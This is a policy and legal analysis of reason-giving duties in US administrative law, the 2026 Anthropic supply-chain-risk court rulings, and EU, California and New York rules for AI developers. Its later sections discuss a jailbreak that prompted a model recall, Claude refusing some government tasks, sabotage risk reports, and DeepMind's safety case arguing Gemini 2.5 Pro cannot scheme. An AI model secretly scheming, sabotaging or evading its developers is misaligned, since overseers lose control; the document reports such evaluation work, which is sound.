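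Pierce himself wants the Court to keep the strong test. Because Congress rarely passes major laws with support from both parties, presidents act alone and their successors reverse what they did. Government lawyers once changed position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found as many as 20 changes in three years. Pierce thinks the country can live with policies of the left or the right but not with sharp swings between them, and that a duty to justify each change with evidence limits the swings. He would extend that duty to the President. Sunstein (2022), in *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change*, likewise valued hard look review as protection against political decisions that override science. But it also protects bad policies along with good ones. As Rehnquist argued in the seatbelt case, voters who elect a new government may reasonably expect it to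 change course.

In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) would keep the seatbelt test but apply it lightly. He thinks the seatbelt majority stated the right test but misapplied it to automatic belts, and that the census ruling had no basis in the Act. In his reading, courts before 1946 struck down only decisions that expressed a "whim". He took that word from a 1936 opinion on telephone companies' accounts, but even there the court went through the companies' objections one by one.

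Much of Bolinder's article concerns *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to choices that a statute leaves to an agency. They first decide how much discretion Congress gave, then check that the agency used it in a reasoned way. Bolinder illustrates the difference with the 2025 railway case. Federal law requires a "detailed" environmental statement, and judges decide what "detailed" means. Which details a particular railway calls for is mostly a factual question, on which judges defer to the agency. If a law required a "detailed" account of an AI model's risks, judges would similarly interpret the word, and could then give the developer or regulator some freedom over which tests to describe.

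The Court has shown little sign of abandoning the seatbelt decision. It cited the decision in *Loper Bright*, relied on the duty to explain changes in the 2025 e-cigarette case, and enforced the duty to answer comments against the EPA in 2024. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* found that the Court had begun to use the test to make officials take public responsibility for their choices, by rejecting pretexts and explanations that shift blame. That purpose may appeal to justices who distrust judge-made procedure. But the railway decision, which Kavanaugh wrote, points towards lighter review, at least of environmental statements.

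If Stiglitz's findings carry over to the review of reasons, softening the wording of the test might affect agencies' win rates less than Pierce fears. A return to the 1935 approach would matter much more, because agencies would have little need to write down their reasons when they decide if their lawyers could supply them later. A legislature that wanted AI developers to record their reasons when they decide could avoid this uncertainty by spelling out the duty in the statute, including when the reasons are due and what they must cover.

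## What happened when courts reviewed a government decision against an AI company?

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court for Northern California found the first designation arbitrary and capricious. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. The same officials made both designations in the same week, over the same dispute, so comparing the rulings helps to separate the effects of the statute, the record and the deference judges give to national security claims.

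### The quarrel over Claude

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Lin's ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes a good working relationship before the dispute. The Department had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

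Under the contract, the Department could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

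On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk. The Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

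The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with the company. "This decision is final," he wrote. The formal documents came the following week: a memorandum dated 2 March, a determination dated 3 March and a letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March.

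### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The Department relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which covers sensitive military systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018 for federal agencies generally. Both require the written finding on less intrusive measures, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
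| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" how it works | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works |
| Where Anthropic sued | a federal trial court | the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |

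### The four-page memorandum

Lin called the record for the section 3252 designation "slim". The government's entire analysis was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors. According to Michael, the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operational decisions, taken the dispute to the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

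The evidence contradicted most of this. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Department is running it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no contrary evidence and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

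The "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the Department could call to ask for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. An officer in the middle of an operation might reasonably dislike having to make that call, but deciding on such requests is much less than a general power to approve operations. The questioning of a military operation was one executive's remark to a software contractor, and Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

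Anthropic's technical evidence was not in the government's file, but Lin admitted it as background because the file did not explain how the technology worked. The government had also relied on part of that evidence.

Hegseth's determination repeated the statute's wording that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Neither the memorandum nor the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees contained the discussion of those measures that section 3252 requires. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had offered to help the Department do. The government argued in court that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that the memorandum had not mentioned subcontractors, and that the ordinary rules on excluding companies seemed to cover them anyway.

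The Department had also broken its own regulation, which requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation in 2025, but the Department had not amended the regulation. Following the rule would have kept the assessment away from the person negotiating the contract.

### Changing reasons and evidence of pretext

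The government then changed its explanation during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had challenged this, a second statement covered only the risk from future updates. In the final briefs, government lawyers wrote that live access to the model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a later version.

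The memorandum had already made part of that argument when it mentioned hard-to-detect changes by the vendor, but only as a secondary point. The government was now defending the designation without its main argument. It also had to explain why the Department's own testing would miss such changes, and it offered no evidence that it would.

Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, citing the census case. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, and the analysis was dated the following Monday. The government replied that an official may have a preference before the formal process, as the Supreme Court accepted in a 2022 immigration case. In that case, however, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question, while the designation was complete two business days after Hegseth's announcement.

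Other government conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Michael's email was outside the record, but Lin admitted it under the exception for bad faith and said the ruling did not depend on it. On appeal, a higher court could therefore exclude the email and still find the timing and the changing reasons in the record.

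Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds. The memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrust, and Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government had punished protected speech. Anthropic also had no chance to correct the Department's mistake about live access before the punishment took effect.

### What Lin cancelled

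Hegseth's post on X raised the question of whether a court can review a social media announcement. The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, since no statute allowed it. Lin held that the ban was a final agency action, which a court could review despite its informality. The Secretary had issued it in unqualified terms, effective immediately, and the Department could enforce it by quietly refusing to work with companies that disobeyed.

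Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But Lin found that eight agencies besides the Department had issued unlawful orders when they carried out the President's instruction. The agencies called these orders "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin rejected that description because agency after agency had announced that it was following the President. Five other agencies had begun to comply without clearly reaching a final decision, and Lin ruled for them on the claim of unlawful action.

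The government asked for remand without vacatur. Judge Lin refused because the designation was wrong in substance as well as procedure. A preliminary injunction had already blocked the designation for five months, and the government had shown no harm to national security in that time.

### Katsas's reasons for upholding the exclusion

The section 4713 case proceeded separately in the D.C. Circuit. A panel of Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined in April to suspend the exclusion and heard argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess the Secretary.

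Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. He first described how Anthropic controls what Claude will do. The company trains restrictions into the model, for example against helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a written set of values such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic accepted that these restrictions stop Claude from doing things the company wishes to prevent. They had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad then left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

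The court also had to decide whether this was a supply chain risk within the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, gives the dictionary meanings Katsas relied on. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes, Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

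This reading also let the court answer Anthropic's best factual point, that it had no remote switch. The court reasoned that Anthropic still shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Department could not go on using a model "trapped in amber". This is a strong practical argument, because a military that relies on a fast-improving technology depends on its supplier for new versions.

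Katsas accepted, on the question of less intrusive measures, that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to a long and uncertain inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor. Anthropic also argued that no real urgency excused the Department's failure to give advance notice. The majority held that any mistake about notice was harmless because the Department had sent a fuller notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to change the decision on 3 June. The majority rejected the due process claim for similar reasons, holding that the need for speed justified a hearing after the exclusion.

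The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the advocacy.

Thayer (2026), a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the Department, had made the operational argument a month earlier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by saying "national security", but he thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

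### Henderson's dissent

At the hearing, Judge Henderson saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The dissent was based on the meaning of the statute.

The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson read it in light of those terms to cover only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. The law's history supported this reading, because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". On this reading, the statute does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

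Henderson then argued that if enforcing a contractual limit is manipulation, as the majority's definition implies, a contractor willing and able to enforce one poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the Department finds the limit unreasonable. The company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The statute's text gives some support to each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older military statute has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert", so it probably meant the newer law to reach further. The newer law also lists extracting data, which need not be malicious. But ordinary software licences limit what a buyer may do, so under the dictionary meanings the majority used, their sellers also control a product and decline to allow some uses. CCIA, whose members sell to governments,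 complained that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that Congress's words describe different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

A broad definition of risk makes the other conditions in section 4713 more important, especially the finding on less intrusive measures. If almost any restriction can count as a risk, that finding is the main safeguard against an official excluding a supplier to win a contract dispute, but the majority reviewed it lightly.

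### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts did not contradict each other on that point, because Anthropic's open insistence on its terms can be manipulation by "any person" without being subversion by an adversary.

The definition also determined which facts mattered. Under section 3252, the Department needed some reason to expect covert sabotage. The memorandum described only one way this could happen in any detail, and evidence that Anthropic could not access a deployed model undermined it. As Katsas read section 4713, Anthropic could create the risk before delivery by training a refusal into the model, so its lack of access afterwards did not help its case much.

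The judges also drew different conclusions from similar events. Katsas counted the tasks that Claude had refused as support for the exclusion. Lin discussed one such episode, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one built for government, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A court that defers to the government's judgment can accept either account, because Claude did refuse and Anthropic did respond. But the episode is weak evidence of how the government version would behave in a military operation.

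Neither explanation accounts for the disagreement over less intrusive measures, because both statutes require the same finding. Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but wanted evidence that officials had compared exclusion with something milder. Katsas, who thought that assessments of national security called for "more deference", accepted that making the comparison would take too long. That is a second-order reason, the kind defenders of light review think courts should accept. It is a sensible reason for not examining every use of Claude, but a less convincing one for not considering simpler options, such as excluding Claude only from combat systems. Under *Chenery*, this reason could support the exclusion only if Hegseth had given it himself, in March or when he refused reconsideration in June.

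The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin pointed to a government brief stating that the Department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If that was true, signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation, so the refusal cannot have been the whole explanation. Lin's reading fits the sequence of events better, although the contract plainly started the quarrel and the Department would probably have stopped buying Claude even without a public argument. It is harder to tell whether the Department would also have designated the company a security risk.

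The majority's treatment of notice is the most troubling part of the ruling for anyone who wants reasons to influence decisions. In August, in a case on whether a company called Hesai was a "Chinese military company", the D.C. Circuit had said it could not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic did get a hearing of sorts after the decision, but it had to persuade the same Secretary who had told the public that the decision was final. It then lost in court partly because he had not changed his mind.

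### Where the litigation stands

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Department and its contractors cannot use Claude in the Department's systems. Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation, the other agencies' orders and the wider ban on commercial dealings.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026), a civil rights database summary, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court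 would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

The government had also appealed the preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

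### Government decisions about releasing models

Both lawsuits concerned a purchase. The government also intervened in the release of AI models in 2026, and the public received much less explanation for that intervention.

An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Ten days later the administration imposed export controls on two models Anthropic had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was available only to companies Anthropic had vetted, while Fable, a comparable model with extra safeguards, was available to everyone else. The directive concerned foreign use, but late that Friday Anthropic shut down access to both. According to Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt and a critic of the decision, the trigger was a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had warned about it.

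The administration had a reasonable case for speed and some secrecy. Attackers can learn how to use a jailbreak from a detailed public account of it, and the weakness stays open while the government waits for comments. The procurement statutes already let an official delay notice when security is urgent (section 4713) and limit disclosure (section 3252). But both sections still require a written determination, and section 4713 requires notice as soon as practicable afterwards. In the section 3252 case, the government defended its lack of notice by citing the power to limit disclosure, yet it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

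The government has a weaker duty to give reasons for export controls. Controls on commercial technology usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it cannot ordinarily ask a court whether the government considered a narrower control or examined the evidence that the jailbreak worked. The decision that took two models away from their users was largely beyond the kind of review the Department faced in two courts over its decision to stop buying Claude.

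Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as evidence that the United States needs a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic continued both lines of models after the interruption, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and announcing a new version of Mythos alongside it.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the government made a request instead of issuing an order, and the company began with a limited preview. A request is quick, and a company can agree to it without admitting that its model is dangerous. But a request usually leaves no final decision or administrative record for a court to review. Lin's treatment of the post on X suggests that a court may look past the informal label if officials demand compliance and can punish a refusal. However, a company that has agreed voluntarily is unlikely to sue, and its customers would struggle to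 show that the government had decided anything.

The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence to include any "form of permission" from an agency. If a developer could not in practice release a model until officials approved it, a court might treat the approval as a licence even though the executive order disclaims a licensing system. A formal licence would give the government more power over releases, but a refusal would come with a record and reasons that the developer could challenge.

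The government has not published the framework it uses to review models, and a lawsuit seeks its disclosure. Publication would matter even if the framework were not binding. The e-cigarette companies could at least compare the Food and Drug Administration's refusals with guidance they had read, which developers and the public cannot do with a secret framework. Some parts, such as the questions officials use to test for dangerous knowledge, may have to stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. The case for secrecy is weaker for the criteria for a decision, the officials who make it and their deadline.

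## What reasons must AI developers give now, and how good are they?

Companies that release powerful AI models must now give some explanation too, but to regulators and readers of their websites instead of courts. The European Union requires the most. Its AI Act of 2024 makes companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. Narrower laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish what they tested and what they found.

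### The EU's model report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tells companies how they can show that they have met the Act's requirements. Outside experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company that signs must write a model report before it puts a model on the EU market. A measure entitled "Reasons for proceeding" requires the report to contain:

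- "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with the safety margins the company used;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold";
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders such as governments had any input and how independent evaluators' findings informed the decision.

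Because of the safety margin, a company cannot justify deployment just by reporting a test score below the threshold. Suppose tests show that a model gives novices little help in making a pathogen. The company must still allow for the possibility that its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, that the model will improve after the tests, and that users will get round the safeguards.

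The second item requires more than the Administrative Procedure Act does, because US courts do not normally make an agency predict what would prove it wrong. The company must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs. If the company itself changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. For example, a developer whose justification relied on a filter would have to do this before switching the filter off.

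The report must also describe how the company ran and scored its tests, and include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples must be random, so the company cannot pick only the flattering ones. A regulator could use them to check whether the company's conclusion follows from its own measurements, much as Ralph Striker used the cement-kiln data.

A signatory also needs a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so the criteria should exist before the company applies them. The company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. The US National Environmental Policy Act, by contrast, lets an agency choose a harmful option once it has described the harm. The weakness of the EU approach is that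 the company writes the criteria itself, although it has to justify them.

Companies must send the report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for proceeding. The drafters therefore let companies delay the test details but not the reasons, which fits the *Chenery* rule against justifications first given after the decision.

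The Code covers alternatives in less detail. It mentions staged access as a possible safeguard, such as opening a model only to vetted users or withholding its weights at first. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must fix them, restrict the release or cancel it. But a company that finds its risks acceptable does not have to compare a full release with a delayed or limited one. If a model only just met the company's criteria, the company could release it to everyone without explaining why a month with vetted users would not have been better.

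The company has only a limited duty to address outside criticism. It must attach any available reports from its independent evaluators, or justify having used none, and say whether and how their input informed the decision. It need not answer their objections one by one, and people it did not choose as evaluators have no right to an answer.

The Code's record-keeping rules also leave a gap. A signatory must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after release and keep track of its "key decisions", but it need not compile its record of those decisions into one file until the AI Office asks. A file compiled that late deserves the caution that the US Supreme Court showed in *Overton Park*, unless the documents in it date from the time of the decision.

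Companies mostly don't have to report on models they keep internal. The promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable covers development and internal use, but the report is due only when the model reaches the market. A company could use a model for a year to help build its successor without reporting on it, as long as it never offered the model to anyone else.

### What the AI Office can do about weak reasons

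Signing the Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means how they do so, and signatories have no guarantee that following the Code is enough. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July, just before enforcement began, how its safety work corresponds to the Code.

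Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has said it will still begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if those are not sufficient.

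The AI Office soon used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes formal requests that the Office sent on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many safety incidents had recently occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. This request resembles the Code's test of whether a justification still holds.

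The main difficulty is checking what companies report. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. A judge reviewing an agency has the agency's file and usually an opposing party who has searched it for mistakes, while the AI Office has the company's report and whatever its own staff can find. The public gets even less, because signatories need only publish a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

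A poor justification can therefore lead to questions, an order or a fine, but the Code gives members of the public no way to have a badly explained release set aside. The company is better protected, because if the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model, the EU treaty would require the Commission to state its reasons, and the company could challenge them in court.

### California requires disclosure, not justification

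The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in the system card, which most large developers already publish with a new model.

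The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. So a developer need not summarise its assessment of whether a model flatters individual users into bad decisions.

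California's statute does not require a developer to explain why its assessment results justified releasing a model. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments as part of the decision to deploy, but this only describes a procedure. The transparency rules do require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a developer that redacts a published document to justify the redaction.

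The duty to explain a change is close to the one in *Fox*, and Anthropic's framework is an early example. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to stop training models whenever it could not be sure its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic acknowledged the change and argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the world could be less safe. That explanation would probably satisfy the *Fox* majority. Justice Kennedy would also have wanted to know why the original considerations no longer counted, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge.

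The law also makes developers liable for breaking their own frameworks and for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This is California's nearest equivalent to the rule against pretext. A developer could break the law by publishing a safety finding that its own tests contradicted, but not by publishing an accurate finding with a thin argument. The rule on frameworks has the same drawback as the e-cigarette ruling, which is that vague promises are hard to break.

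Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Employees who assess these risks have separate protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and they can sue if the company retaliates. They may be best able to compare the published account with what happened inside the company.

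California covers internal use more directly than the EU does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so nobody outside the government can criticise them.

### New York and the question of federal law

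New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, found that the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Companies that only build on other developers' models are exempt.

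New York's main addition is a specialist regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will be able to make rules. Those rules could specify what a report must contain, within the limits of the statute. Large developers will also file disclosure statements with the office and contribute to its costs, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

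| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations whose models are available in New York |
| When | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Before or at release | Before or at release, from January 2027 |
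| To whom | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, and a state office for internal use | The public, and a new state office |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Federal law could displace both state laws. California's statute provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that New York's governor first signed the act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but Congress could. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican,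 and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

The Senate draft would change who has to give reasons. A federal agency that blocked a model would ordinarily owe the developer reasons, as it would for refusing a licence. If the agency allowed a model, people who thought it dangerous would find it much harder to sue, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. The bill could also remove the state disclosure rules, which would leave the public knowing less about the models the government allowed unless the bill required developers to publish their reasons. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of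 state laws to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### What developers publish

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. In a comparison with the EU Code, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks from five of the eight companies it examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are Chinese.

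These frameworks set thresholds in advance. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company tests whether a model is approaching one of these levels and, if so, adds safeguards.

A system card or model card reports the tests on one model. Even a long card can leave out the rational connection between the test results and the decision to release the model. For example, a card might report the model's score on a biology test, describe a filter and announce a release date without explaining why the company thought the filter was enough.

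Risk reports and safety cases come closer to stating reasons. Anthropic has published reports arguing that the risk of its models secretly sabotaging its work is low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of them in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a critic can say which step fails.

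### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most detailed public test of such an argument concerns Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, published its first model card about three weeks later, and posted the safety case in May. A Google executive explained the gap by saying the first release was experimental. California's law, which was not yet in force, requires the report at or before release, though it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might try to use that exemption for an "experimental" release, but its argument would be weak if millions of ordinary users had access.

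DeepMind's researchers argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Their argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it performed poorly on tests designed to measure them.

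DeepMind's scheming inability safety case is a serious attempt to connect evidence to a conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) calls it unusually explicit by the field's standards and praises DeepMind for releasing the tests. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They set out to show that the system was not safe, a technique meant to counter the DeepMind writers' natural wish to confirm their own conclusion.

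The reviewers first had trouble working out what the document was for. They compared it with the model card and DeepMind's safety framework, but could not tell whether it had informed the deployment decision or was only exploratory research. If it was only research, it was unfair of the reviewers to hold it to the standard of a justification for deployment, but then the public had no detailed argument about scheming that it could tie to the decision. A court reviewing an agency would not face this uncertainty, because the agency must identify the reasons on which it acted.

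The scope of the safety case was also unclear. It covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or who would supervise it. The reviewers could not tell whether this meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The argument for a model that drafts text for one research group needs to be very different from the argument for one that can change code used by billions of people.

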